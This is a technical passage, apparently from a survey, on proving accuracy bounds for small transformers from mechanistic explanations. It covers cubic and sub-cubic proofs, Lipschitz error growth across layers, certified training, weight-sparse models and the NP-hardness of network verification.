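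Position also has a small effect, which the program sets to its worst value in each case. It uses the worst order for the numbers and, separately, the most harmful value that the position-dependent part of the OV circuit could take at any position. Some of the resulting cases match no real sequence, so the bound is looser but still valid.

The cubic proof gives an average accuracy bound of 0.9531 and takes about $2^{25}$ (34 million) operations. Running every sequence takes about $2^{47}$, four million times as many. On average, the cubic proof leaves 4.7% of sequences uncertified, but the networks fail on only 0.08%, so nearly all the uncertified answers are right.

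The saving increases with the length of the sequence. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 networks on longer sequences and, in one setting, on numbers up to 127:

| Task | Operations to run every sequence | Operations for the cubic proof | Cubic bound | Sub-cubic bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 numbers, 0 to 63 | $2^{47}$ | $2^{25}$ | 0.953 | 0.702 |
| 5 numbers, 0 to 63 | $2^{54}$ | $2^{26}$ | 0.941 | 0.705 |
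| 10 numbers, 0 to 63 | $2^{86}$ | $2^{28}$ | 0.914 | 0.674 |
| 10 numbers, 0 to 127 | $2^{96}$ | $2^{31}$ | 0.882 | 0.622 |
| 20 numbers, 0 to 63 | $2^{148}$ | $2^{29}$ | 0.884 | 0.561 |

With 20 numbers there are about $10^{36}$ sequences, and running the model on all of them would take roughly $2^{70}$ times the computation that trained GPT-3. The cubic proof takes less than two minutes. For the longer tasks, Gross and colleagues could estimate the true accuracy only by sampling. The estimates are all at least 0.995, and the bounds do not depend on the samples.

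### Avoiding the loop over three numbers

The cubic proof is called cubic because its program loops over three numbers at once, so the computation it requires grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. A sub-cubic proof can loop over only two at a time, so it has to rely more on the mechanistic explanation.

In the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, attention to the largest number usually gives the right answer a lead of at least 7. A smaller number typically contributes up to about 43 in favour of some wrong answer, before weighting by attention. A number one less than the largest gets about a third as much attention as the largest, which reduces its contribution to about 13, still enough to matter. The contribution falls to about 1.1 for a number three less than the largest, and to about 0.3 for a number four less.

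Once the gap is wide enough, it makes little difference which smaller number appears. The program can therefore replace every number beyond the gap with a fictitious one that combines the worst attention score among them with the most harmful output, even if these come from two different numbers. It counts any sequence whose second-largest number is inside the gap as wrong, which alone leaves out about 6.9% of sequences.

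The required gaps are typically between 1 and 5, but the obvious way to find them takes longer than running the model on every sequence. The proof's length includes only storing the gaps and checking that they work, so a short proof can take a lot of computation to find.

### The mean-plus-difference trick

The sub-cubic proof also has to bound sums whose terms share a variable. Suppose that $y$ is 0 or 1, and

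$$f=10y,\qquad g=10-10y\pm0.1,$$

where the adversary chooses the sign. The sum is always 10 give or take 0.1, so its minimum is 9.9. If the program minimises each term separately, it gets $f=0$ at $y=0$ and $g=-0.1$ at $y=1$, for a total of −0.1. That bound is valid but loose for the same reason as in interval propagation, since it relies on $y$ being 0 and 1 at once.

The mean-plus-difference trick first splits $g$ into its average for each $y$, which is $10-10y$, and a remainder of ±0.1. The program adds the average to $f$ and gets 10 for both values of $y$. It then minimises the remainder separately, which gives −0.1, so the total is 9.9, the true minimum. In general, for functions $f(x,y)$ and $g(y,z)$, with $\bar g(y)$ for the average of $g$ over $z$,

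$$\min_{x,y,z}\,[f+g]\;\ge\;\min_{x,y}\,[f(x,y)+\bar g(y)]+\min_{y,z}\,[g(y,z)-\bar g(y)].$$

Each minimum on the right involves only two variables, so the program never loops over all three. The inequality holds for any function of $y$ in place of $\bar g$, but it is tight only if the remainder is small. If $f$ is always 0 and $g$ is 0 when $y=0$ but either 0 or 20 when $y=1$, minimizing $f$ and $g$ separately gives the correct answer of 0, while the trick gives −10.

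In the transformers, one such shared variable is the wrong answer under consideration. Both the direct path and the attention head add to that answer's score. If the program bounds the two contributions separately, it can take the largest value of each from a different wrong answer and add them as if they came from the same one. The direct path varies little with the final number, so its average accounts for most of its contribution. The program can add that average to the attention head's contribution for each wrong answer and bound only the small remainder separately.

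The sub-cubic proof certifies an average accuracy of at least 0.702 with the trick and 0.349 without it, using about $2^{21}$ operations in both cases. The benefit is smaller for longer sequences. With 20 numbers, the bounds are 0.561 with the trick and 0.486 without it.

### Replacing a table with a simpler one

The remaining proofs try to avoid computing some tables in full. The attention scores form a 64-by-64 table. Each score depends almost entirely on the size of the attended number, as expected from the explanation, so the table is very nearly the product of one column and one row. Singular value decomposition splits the table into a sum of such products, ordered by size, and the largest is about 620 times the next. The program can therefore use only the largest product and bound the error from leaving out the rest.

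The way it bounds the error makes a big difference. Adding the same amount to every attention score has no effect on the attention weights, so the program needs to bound only the differences within each row. For a row $a$ and a matrix $B$,

$$\max_{i,j}\big[(aB)_i-(aB)_j\big]\;\le\;\sum_k|a_k|\,\max_{i,j}\,(B_{ki}-B_{kj}).$$

For example, let $a=(1,1)$ and let the rows of $B$ be $(100,101)$ and $(50,50)$. The product $aB$ is $(150,151)$, so the true difference is 1, and the formula also gives 1. A standard bound based on $B$'s largest singular value gives about 317, because it depends on the size of the entries even when those in each row are nearly equal.

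Applying these methods to the networks for four numbers gives the following averages:

| Proof | Operations | Bound | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | $2^{47}$ | 0.9992 | $2^{30}$ |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 0.9531 | $2^{14}$ |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 0.702 | $2^{13}$ |
| Attention scores approximated | $2^{22}$ | 0.675 | $2^{12}$ |
| Attention scores approximated, singular-value bound only | $2^{22}$ | 0.284 | $2^{12}$ |
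| Direct path approximated | $2^{21}$ | 0.633 | $2^{13}$ |
| Direct path approximated, singular-value bound only | $2^{21}$ | 0.0000034 | $2^{13}$ |
| Both approximated, attention matrices never multiplied out | $2^{21}$ | 0.283 | $2^{13}$ |

A bound of 0.0000034 amounts to about 57 sequences out of 16.8 million, presumably ones that repeat a single number four times. In the last row, the program bounds the error in each attention matrix separately, and these errors compound when it combines them.

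At this model size, the approximations take about as many operations as the plain sub-cubic proof, but their operation count would grow more slowly as the model gets larger. The OV circuit limits this advantage because all these proofs compute its full table. Gross and colleagues attribute this partly to an incomplete explanation of the circuit. They know that it copies numbers, but they don't understand how it represents 64 numbers with vectors of length 32 well enough to bound the result with less computation.

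### How much a proof leaves unexplained

The last column of the table measures how much of the network a proof treats as a black box. Gross and colleagues define a proof's unexplained dimensionality as the number of values still needed to describe the network's behaviour if the structure the proof relies on is correct. A proof that runs the network on every sequence relies on no structure, so it needs 64 scores for each of the $64^4$ sequences, or $64^5=2^{30}$ values. The cubic proof relies on the division into three paths, which leaves three 64 by 64 tables and two smaller ones for position. Together these hold 12,800 values, or about $2^{14}$.

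Across the 102 proof strategies, those with fewer unexplained dimensions tend to be shorter. This supports the idea that understanding a network helps to shorten proofs about it, but part of the relationship holds by construction, since a program has to look up each unexplained value at least once. In the table, all the proofs that need less compute than the cubic one have between $2^{12}$ and $2^{13}$ unexplained dimensions, so the measure hardly distinguishes between them. The measure also doesn't test whether the assumed structure is correct. An explanation could leave very little unexplained and still be wrong, and only a poor accuracy bound would then reveal the problem.

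These proofs also use only a modest understanding of the networks. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that most of the proofs use little more than facts about which variables matter most. The proof has to use the fact that larger numbers get more attention only when the program can no longer compute the full attention table. Working on the proofs did show, however, that the direct path depends little on the final number, since replacing the path with its average over all final numbers hardly changed the bound.

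### Do more faithful explanations give tighter bounds?

Across all the strategies, the proofs that rely most on the explanation have the loosest bounds, which suggests that better explanations don't give tighter bounds. Gross and colleagues describe this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups reverses when the groups are combined. A shorter proof has to simplify the network more, which loses accuracy even if the explanation is good. A fair comparison therefore applies the same strategy to different networks, using proofs of the same length.

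The comparison used the ratio of the largest singular value of each network's attention table to the second largest to measure how closely the table matches the product of one column and one row. A higher ratio means a closer approximation. Among strategies that use this approximation, a higher ratio went with a tighter bound. The trend was clearest for the strategy that bounds the error using singular values, where differences in the ratio account for about 41% of the variation in the bound ($R^2 = 0.41$). In the four other settings, with longer sequences or a larger vocabulary, $R^2$ ranged from 0.22 to 0.42.

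The effect is small. Increasing the ratio by one standard deviation, about 130, raises the bound by less than 0.03 on the fitted line. Some of the correlation probably also follows from how the two quantities are calculated. The largest singular value of what the approximation leaves out is essentially the second singular value of the table, so this strategy's error bound depends on one of the two numbers in the ratio. The result shows that more faithful explanations give tighter bounds, as expected, for one approximation in one kind of network. It is weaker evidence that accuracy bounds could rank explanations in general.

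### Modular addition and the MLP layer

The networks discussed so far have no MLP layers, which contain most of the weights in a typical transformer. Modular addition is a standard test case for networks with such a layer. The network receives $a$ and $b$ and outputs the remainder of $a+b$ after division by a fixed number $p$. Gross and colleagues planned to extend their approach to modular addition, and *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) addresses this task.

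Earlier work on these networks did not explain how the MLP layer works. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out an algorithm for a one-layer transformer and described all of its components in simple terms, but not how the MLP layer computes the values the algorithm requires. The same year, Zhong and colleagues studied a related family of networks and described what the layer computes in one of them by running it on every input. *Modular addition without black-boxes* points out that such a description is as large as the layer itself, so it compresses nothing, and that it would be infeasible to compute for larger inputs.

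The alternative is to understand the layer as a form of numerical integration. The network has to give each candidate answer $c$ a score such as $\cos(k(a+b-c))$, which is largest when $c$ is correct. Here $k$ is $2\pi/p$ times a whole number. Suppose that a neuron with phase $\varphi$ receives

$$\cos(ka+\varphi)+\cos(kb+\varphi)=2\cos\!\big(\tfrac{k(a-b)}{2}\big)\cos\!\big(\tfrac{k(a+b)}{2}+\varphi\big),$$

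applies a ReLU, and contributes to the score of $c$ with weight $\cos(kc+2\varphi)$. Setting aside the factor that depends on $a-b$, the sum over many neurons with different phases approximates the integral

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\Big[\cos\!\big(\tfrac{k(a+b)}{2}+\varphi\big)\Big]\cos(kc+2\varphi)\,d\varphi=\tfrac23\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big).$$

Each neuron supplies one rectangle under the curve, and the total is the required score.

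An explanation like this can give a bound without the network being run on every input. The function inside the integral has a slope of at most 2, so with $n$ evenly spaced phases the sum of rectangles differs from the integral by at most $20/n$, whatever $a$, $b$ and $c$ are. For 500 neurons, the difference is at most 0.04, compared with a largest possible score of 0.67. In a trained network, the phases are unevenly spaced and the weights are not exact cosines. Proving a bound therefore requires measuring these departures for each neuron and assuming that they combine in the most harmful way. This work grows with the number of neurons, while checking every input takes $p^2$ runs of the network.

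### Two explanations of the same network

Modular addition is one example of a group operation, which combines two elements of a set into a third according to certain rules. Another is doing two shuffles of a deck of cards in a row, which has the same effect as some single shuffle. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, Wilson Wu and colleagues noticed in 2024 that two teams, led by Chughtai and by Stander, had analysed the same model trained on such operations and given contradictory explanations that both appeared valid.

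Proofs of accuracy give a way to compare such explanations, because each explanation suggests a program for bounding the network's accuracy. If an explanation describes the wrong mechanism, the real mechanism is in its residual, and a pessimal ablation of the residual should make the bound useless. The programs compared must use similar amounts of compute, because running the network on every input gives a perfect bound without any explanation.

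Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider this approach promising because it takes into account many of the qualities that philosophers of science look for in an explanation. One quality in their framework is being hard to vary, which means that no small change to the explanation increases the logarithm of its accuracy minus its complexity. Proofs approximately measure both terms, since a tight bound requires an accurate explanation and a short proof requires a simple one. However, the method doesn't determine how much accuracy a given reduction in length is worth. For example, the sub-cubic proof is a sixteenth as long as the cubic one, but its bound is 25 percentage points lower, and the method provides no way to decide which contains the better explanation.

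A poor bound also doesn't refute an explanation, because the proof may use the explanation poorly. The mean-plus-difference trick doubled the sub-cubic bound without any change to the networks or the explanation of how they work. So if two rival explanations give different bounds, the gap may come from the ingenuity of whoever wrote the proofs.

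## Why bounds loosen with depth, and training networks to keep them tight

Even an accurate explanation can give a loose bound if the network is deep. Each layer of the explanation differs slightly from the real layer, later layers act on those differences, and a proof has to allow for every way the differences might combine.

### How an error grows from layer to layer

Suppose an explanation replaces each layer of a network with a simplified version. Given the same input, the two versions of a layer differ by at most $e$. Let $L$ be the Lipschitz constant of each real layer, and let $E_n$ be the largest possible error after $n$ layers. The next layer stretches the error it receives by a factor of at most $L$, and its simplification adds a new error, so

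$$E_{n+1}\le L\,E_n+e,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad E_n\le e\,(1+L+L^2+\dots+L^{n-1}).$$

For 20 layers and an error of 0.01 at each, everything depends on $L$:

| Lipschitz constant of each layer | Bound on the final error |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 1.1 | 0.57 |
| 1.5 | 66 |
| 2 | 10,486 |

A factor of 2 per layer is realistic for a bound on a transformer, because each block adds its output to its input. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) point out in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* that a block with a Lipschitz constant of only 1 might copy its input, and the sum would then double any change.

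The errors may also partly cancel. If no layer amplifies them and they are independent with a mean of zero, their total is typically about $0.01\times\sqrt{20}\approx0.045$. Depending on what one knows about how the 20 errors combine, one can estimate their total as 0.045, or bound it by 0.2 or by 10,486.

Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants can give a loose bound even when each constant is exact. Suppose a network has 20 linear layers, where the odd-numbered layers double the first coordinate and halve the second, and the even-numbered layers do the reverse. Each pair of layers leaves its input unchanged, so the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but the product of the layers' constants is $2^{20}$, or about a million. The network would reach that bound only if every layer doubled the same change to the input, and here each layer halves the coordinate that the previous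 one doubled. One could find the true constant of this network by multiplying the matrices together, but with ReLUs between the matrices, no single product describes the network on all inputs.

### Four matrices in one attention head

The same loss appears in the one-layer transformers that output the largest of four numbers. The table of attention scores in these networks is a product of four matrices. To avoid multiplying them out, Gross and colleagues separated the one or two largest simple components of each matrix, calculated their contribution exactly, and bounded the remainder.

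In the network they studied most closely, the remainder changes the difference between two scores in the same row by less than 1.85. They tried several ways to bound that change:

| Measure used in the bound | Matrices multiplied, wholly or partly | Each matrix bounded separately |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm (root of the sum of squared entries) | 17 | 2,732 |
| Largest singular value | 10.7 | 43 |
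| Differences within each row | 7.9 | 97 |

In the same units, increasing a number by 1 raises its attention score by about 7, so the real error is too small to change which of two numbers receives more attention. With a bound of 97, a proof can't rule out such a change for numbers up to about 13 apart. A bound of 2,732 is larger than the whole range of scores, so a proof that uses it can't show for any pair of numbers that the larger one gets more attention.

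After Gross and colleagues removed the main components, the remaining matrices looked like noise. Each matrix stretches some directions more than others, but its most-stretched directions are unlikely to line up with those of the next matrix. A bound that treats the matrices separately must cover the worst case, in which these directions do line up.

In the main text of their paper, they call the resulting accuracy bound trivial, which seems too harsh for the best of these methods. The row-difference formula, applied matrix by matrix, overstates the error by a factor of about 50. When the proof also approximates the direct path, using this formula lowers the average accuracy bound from about 0.60 to 0.28. That is a large drop, but 0.28 is still far above the accuracy of guessing among 64 answers, which is less than 2%.

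### Is there a short reason why errors cancel?

Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short, human-readable explanation of why small errors don't compound across layers. Multiplying out the matrices can show that the errors stay small in one attention head, but that calculation gets longer as the model grows. A compact proof would need to replace the calculation with a reason the errors stay small.

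*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that represent more features than they have dimensions. Such a network gives each feature a direction nearly perpendicular to the others, so reading one feature picks up a little interference from the rest. The paper requires this interference to stay below $\varepsilon$ on every input, whereas earlier toy models of superposition required only a small error on average.

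Hänni and colleagues' main example computes the AND of every pair among $m$ yes-or-no features, only a few of which are true at a time. Using one neuron per pair would take about $m^2/2$ neurons. They instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the features and make it respond when at least two features in that subset are true. Averaging the neurons connected to both members of a pair gives their AND, plus a small error from the other features. The number of neurons needed grows only slightly faster than $\sqrt m$, even when the inputs are themselves in superposition.

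When several such layers are stacked, the interference can grow exponentially. Hänni and colleagues prevent this by inserting error-correction layers, each of which divides the interference by a large factor. They prove that a network built this way can compute many steps in sequence while keeping the error below $\varepsilon$ on all but a negligible fraction of inputs.

A simple function with two ReLUs illustrates how error correction can work:

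$$h(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-0.5)-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1.5).$$

The function $h$ turns anything below 0.25 into 0 and anything above 0.75 into 1. If each of 20 layers applies $h$ and then adds a new error of up to 0.01, a value that starts at 0 or 1 is never off by more than 0.01. But $h$ has a slope of 2 between 0.25 and 0.75, so its Lipschitz constant is 2, and the layer-by-layer bound is again 10,486. Someone who knows that the values always stay close to 0 or 1 can prove the 0.01 bound in two lines. A proof can therefore give a tight bound even for a deep network, if the network corrects its errors and an explanation identifies how.

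Randomly initialised networks fit the conjecture better. Hänni and colleagues prove that in a sufficiently wide random layer, one can already read off the AND of every pair, because the errors from many neurons average out. Nobody designed a mechanism in such a layer for an explanation to identify. The theorem has a fairly short proof, but it holds with high probability over random weights, so it doesn't certify any particular network, which an accuracy proof must do.

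Gross and colleagues don't prove their conjecture, and it's unclear how closely these models resemble trained ones. Hänni and colleagues assume that features are either on or off and that few are on at once, which may be wrong for many features in real networks. They do cite weak evidence of error correction from an experiment by Heimersheim and Mendel, in which small changes to GPT-2 small's activations barely affected its output.

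### Why attention is hard to bound

The calculation above requires every layer to have a Lipschitz constant. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) that standard attention has none when its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

A case with three tokens is enough to show why. Let each token be a single number, with values $x$, $t$ and $-t$. The first token gives a token with value $v$ an attention weight proportional to $e^{xv}$, and its output is the weighted average of the three values. At $x=0$ the weights are equal and the output is 0. If $t=10$, raising $x$ to 0.01 raises the output to 0.67, which is 67 times the change in $x$. If $t=100$, the same change raises the output to 57.5, or 5,750 times as much. At $x=0$ the rate of change is

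$$\frac13+\frac{2t^2}{3},$$

and the second term is the variance of the three values. More widely spread tokens make the attention weights shift faster, and nothing limits how far apart they can be.

Attention has a Lipschitz constant on a bounded set of inputs, but *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the known bounds on it grow with the size of the inputs and the length of the sequence. Bounding the sensitivity of the tenth attention layer therefore requires a limit on the activations that reach it. That limit is computed from the earlier layers and loosens with each one, so a deeper network has more estimated layer sensitivities to multiply together, and the estimates for later layers are larger.

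Most transformers rescale their activations before each attention layer, which limits the size of the activations. However, the rescaling divides by the spread of the activations, so it can greatly magnify a change in them when that spread is small.

Kim and colleagues also designed a form of attention that is Lipschitz on all inputs. It compares tokens by the distance between their vectors instead of the dot product, and uses the same weights for queries and keys. One of their bounds contains a factor that grows with the length of the text, from about 18 for 1,000 tokens to 42 for a million, so length is no longer a serious problem. However, this factor is still multiplied by the norms of the layer's weight matrices, and the bound for a stack of such layers is the product of the bounds for each layer.

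### Certified training and its cost in accuracy

All these difficulties concern networks trained only to perform well. Training can also reward tight bounds, as certified training does for image classifiers that should give the same answer throughout a small box around each image.

Ideally, training would minimise the largest loss anywhere in the box, but finding that maximum is as hard as verification. Adversarial training uses a search to find a bad point in the box and minimises the loss there. Certified training minimises an upper bound instead, so the true maximum lies between the two:

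$$\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}\;\le\;\max_{x'\in\text{box}}\mathcal L(x')\;\le\;\mathcal L_{\text{ver}}.$$

The adversarial loss in Bushnaq and colleagues' weight decomposition is a lower bound of the same kind as $\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}$, so training on it gives no certificate, however low the loss gets.

*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) reports that the most successful methods compute $\mathcal L_{\text{ver}}$ by interval propagation. This is surprising because interval bounds are loose. A plausible explanation is that the network adapts to the method during training. If a calculation relies on cancellation, interval propagation overestimates the range of the result and the loss stays high, so training favours calculations that don't rely on cancellation.

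This restriction probably explains some of the accuracy that certified networks lose. Kaulen and colleagues say that such networks generally do far worse than ordinary ones on unaltered images. One of the certified networks in the 2026 verification competition classified only 57% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, while ordinary networks get well over 90%.

Newer methods let the user trade certified accuracy against ordinary accuracy. MTL-IBP minimises

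$$\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{ver}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal L_{\text{adv}},$$

where a larger $\alpha$ puts more weight on the guarantee. SABR applies interval propagation to a smaller box around a bad point that a search has found. Neither quantity has to be an upper bound on the true maximum, so a verifier must still establish the guarantee after training.

Earlier papers usually compared these methods at one setting each. Kaulen and colleagues compared them across the whole trade-off between ordinary and certified accuracy, and found that many published results came from poor tuning. With better tuning, recent progress looked much smaller than reported, especially for larger boxes. SABR generally did best when ordinary accuracy had priority, and MTL-IBP was generally best when certified accuracy had priority.

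The final verification can also take too long to be useful. According to the description of the benchmark for certified networks in Ladner and colleagues' report on the competition, complete verification is a major bottleneck, and better training has little practical value if nobody can check the resulting guarantees with a reasonable amount of computation.

These methods bound the effect of changing the input, but an explanation requires a bound on the effect of changing its residual. In principle, one could start the intervals at the residual's permitted values and penalise the resulting bound on the mismatch during training. This would favour networks in which the residual has little effect, presumably again with some loss of accuracy.

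### Transformers with a Lipschitz limit

Certified training controls a network's sensitivity near the training images, while a Lipschitz constraint controls it for all inputs. Newhouse and colleagues trained language models with a Lipschitz constraint.

They changed the architecture in several ways. Instead of adding a block's output to its input, each layer of an $N$-layer model computes

$$\frac{N-1}{N}\,x+\frac1N\,\mathrm{block}(x),$$

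which can't magnify a change unless the block does. They scaled down the attention scores and removed the usual normalisation. After every training step, they also limited how far each weight matrix could stretch its input. If that limit is 1, the activations stay small enough for attention to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 too.

The results for models with 145 million parameters, trained on internet text, were as follows:

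| Limit on each weight matrix | Lipschitz bound | Next-token accuracy | Largest activation observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary model) | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| 8 | $10^{110}$ | 36.5% | 292 |
| 16 | $10^{264}$ | 39.5% | 160 |

The last model matches the ordinary one but needed four times as much training text. Its Lipschitz bound is useless because it guarantees that the output changes by at most 1 only if the input changes by less than $10^{-264}$, a number too small for the standard 32-bit format to represent.

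The bound grows so fast because a limit of 16 lets the two matrices in an MLP block together amplify a change about 227 times, before the layer averages the result with its input. The bound on attention also grows with the possible size of the activations, which the method has to estimate layer by layer.

The model's true sensitivity is probably much lower than the bound. Across a batch of 393,000 tokens, no activation exceeded 160, so the model operates far from the worst case the bound allows. But small activations don't by themselves imply low sensitivity. Newhouse and colleagues used a simple rule to combine the layers' constants and left tighter methods to future work.

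The model with a bound of 10 has a real guarantee, but it is weaker than it looks because Newhouse and colleagues measure a change by its root mean square over all coordinates. If the input changes by 0.01 on this measure, the output can change by at most 0.1. With 50,000 possible next tokens, that still allows the score of a single token to change by 22 while the others stay fixed, which could easily change the prediction.

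Smaller models did better. A three-layer transformer with about 2 million parameters, trained on Shakespeare, predicted 60% of characters correctly with a Lipschitz bound below 2. Its loss was lower than that of a larger published model, although Newhouse and colleagues caution that the larger model may not have been well tuned. They also compared two simple image classifiers that were both about 45% accurate on unaltered images. The one with a bound of 15.2 lost accuracy more slowly under attack than the one with a bound of 7,619. A shallow network can therefore have a tight bound without losing much accuracy, but they say that their bound still rises rapidly with depth unless they hold the weights to the strictest limit.

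### Fewer weights and smaller circuits

Another approach is to train models so that less is left unexplained. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models whose training forces most weights to be zero. On a set of simple tasks, pruning these models produced circuits about a sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with a similar loss. The circuits performed the tasks without the rest of the network, and removing them severely damaged performance. The removal test matters because a network may have another way to compute the same answer, as Somani found for quotation marks.

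Sparsity could also tighten bounds. Suppose a neuron takes $n$ inputs, each of which may be off by 0.01, with weights of $\pm1/\sqrt n$. If the errors are independent, the neuron's total is typically off by about 0.01, whatever $n$ is. In the worst case, all the errors push the total in the same direction, and the total error is $0.01\sqrt n$, which is 0.32 for 1,000 inputs and 0.032 for 10. Reducing the number of inputs a hundredfold therefore makes the worst-case error ten times smaller, and the benefit would recur at every layer of a deep network.

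That benefit depends on the size of the remaining weights, since a few large ones can make a network as sensitive as many small ones. The evidence for these circuits comes from ablation, so it doesn't bound what the rest of the network could do on an untested input. Sparsity leaves fewer components for a certificate to cover, but someone would still have to compute it.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. The zero weights need no explanation, so this kind of analysis can cover a large part of such a network. However, the same weight can belong to many circuits and contribute differently to each, so explaining every weight separately would not show how the errors in those explanations combine.

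Weight-sparse models also retain only some of the language ability of ordinary ones. To study an existing dense model, one can train a sparse model alongside it, with linear maps called bridges that translate between their activations. Training makes mixtures of sparse and dense layers predict text well, which is an average-case test. A certificate for the sparse model would apply to the dense one only with a further bound on the bridges' error, which would pass through the dense model's remaining layers.

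## Computational hardness, undefined input sets and incomplete decompositions

Much of the looseness in these bounds comes from shortcuts, such as treating each layer separately. Exact verifiers avoid these shortcuts, but every known one can take exponentially long on some networks. Even with unlimited computing power, a proof would still need an exact description of the inputs and harms it covers, and there may be no good bound to prove if a decomposition leaves out something important.

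### How a logic puzzle becomes a network

The basic verification question is whether any permitted input makes the network fail. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that this question is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A question is in NP if every "yes" answer has short evidence that anyone can check quickly. The NP-complete questions are the hardest in NP, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for every question in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

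The argument turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$", and solving it means choosing true or false for each letter so that every clause holds. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression

$$1-\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1-a-b-(1-c)\big)$$

equals 1 if this clause holds and 0 if it doesn't. A network that adds up $m$ such expressions outputs $m$ only when all $m$ clauses hold. The inputs must also be exactly 0 or 1. One way to ensure this is to have the network compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac12)+\mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12-x)$ for each input $x$ between 0 and 1, and to require a result of exactly $\tfrac12$. If "failure" means that the network meets all these conditions at once, a failing input exists only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast, exact verifier would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

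Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in the original proof. For example, the condition that Katz and colleagues used to force inputs close to 0 or 1 also accepts 0.5. The proof also used a failing input as evidence for a "yes", but such an input consists of real numbers, which might take too many digits to write down. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which ReLUs are on and which are off. Once those states are fixed, the network is linear, and standard methods can quickly find a failing input or rule one out. Sälzer and Lange also show that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

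The same difficulty applies to explanations. If an explanation keeps nothing and always outputs zero, its mismatch with the network is the size of the network's output, so proving that the mismatch never exceeds $\delta$ is an ordinary verification problem. Unless P = NP, no method for bounding the effect of a residual can be exact and fast on every network. Fast methods can still give loose bounds, and exact methods can still be fast on many networks.

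### Searching for the smallest explanation

Checking one explanation is computationally hard, and finding the smallest one also involves searching over possible explanations. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) classifies many versions of this search for circuits by their complexity. Earlier work did the same for sufficient reasons, which are sets of input features that determine a prediction.

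| Question about a ReLU network | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Does any permitted input cause a failure? | NP-complete |
| Is there a circuit of at most $k$ neurons that gives the right output on one input? | NP-complete |
| Does the output on one input survive the removal of any $k$ or fewer neurons? | coNP-complete |
| Is there a circuit of at most $k$ neurons that gives the right output on every input? | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
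| Is there a sufficient reason with at most $k$ features? | $\Sigma_2^p$-hard |
| Is there a set of at most $k$ features that preserves the prediction with a given probability? | $\mathrm{NP}^{\mathrm{PP}}$-hard |

The second question concerns a single input, and testing a circuit takes one run of the network, but the question is hard because there are so many circuits to test. The 34-neuron digit network already has $2^{34}$, or 17 billion. The adversarial search in Bushnaq and colleagues' weight decomposition tries to answer a question close to the third. A harmful removal is short evidence for a "no", but no comparably short evidence is known for every "yes". This is what coNP means, and it is one reason the search produces no upper bound.

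The $\Sigma_2^p$ questions involve one search inside another, because they require a set that works for every input. According to *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), results of this kind hold even for networks with a small, fixed number of layers. The last question is thought to be harder still, because testing even one candidate set requires computing a probability, which may mean counting over exponentially many inputs. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (2019) proved the hardness of this question for classifiers written as logical circuits, and later work extended the result to neural networks.

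Approximating the smallest set of relevant features doesn't help much in general. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) proves that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can always find a set within a factor of $d^{1-\alpha}$ of the smallest size, where $d$ is the total number of features and $\alpha$ is any number between 0 and 1. Selecting all $d$ features is always allowed and gives a set at most $d$ times too large, so no fast algorithm can guarantee a much better result.

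Weaker requirements are easier to meet. Adolfi and colleagues show that a quasi-minimal circuit for one input can be found quickly, though the XOR example showed how little quasi-minimality guarantees. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, get a stronger result by averaging. They look for one set $S$ of features for a whole dataset $D$, such that the average of

$$P_z\big(f(z)=f(x)\;\big|\;z_S=x_S\big)$$

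over all $x$ in $D$ is at least some threshold. For a single $x$, holding an extra feature can lower this probability, as in the earlier example with two fair coins, where the output is 1 if either shows heads. On average over all inputs it can't. In the coin example, the average is 62.5% with no coin held, 75% with one held and 100% with both. A greedy deletion algorithm therefore finds a set from which nothing more can be removed, in polynomial time and for any model that runs quickly. The same task for a single prediction is NP-hard.

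These methods are faster but cover fewer inputs, because the result is an average over a finite dataset and gives no information about inputs outside it. The result can also be trivial. If a feature has a different value in every record, such as an exact account balance, holding that feature fixed picks out a single record, which meets the requirement without explaining anything. The methods make more sense for features with a few possible values.

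### The worst network and the trained one

These hardness results concern the worst network of a given size. Researchers construct such networks from logic problems, and training might never produce similar ones. Katz and colleagues made this point in the paper that introduced the result. Their aircraft networks each have 300 ReLUs, with up to $2^{300}$ on/off combinations, but their verifier could ignore many of the ReLUs and proved several properties. Today's verifiers settle most of the queries in the annual verifier competition.

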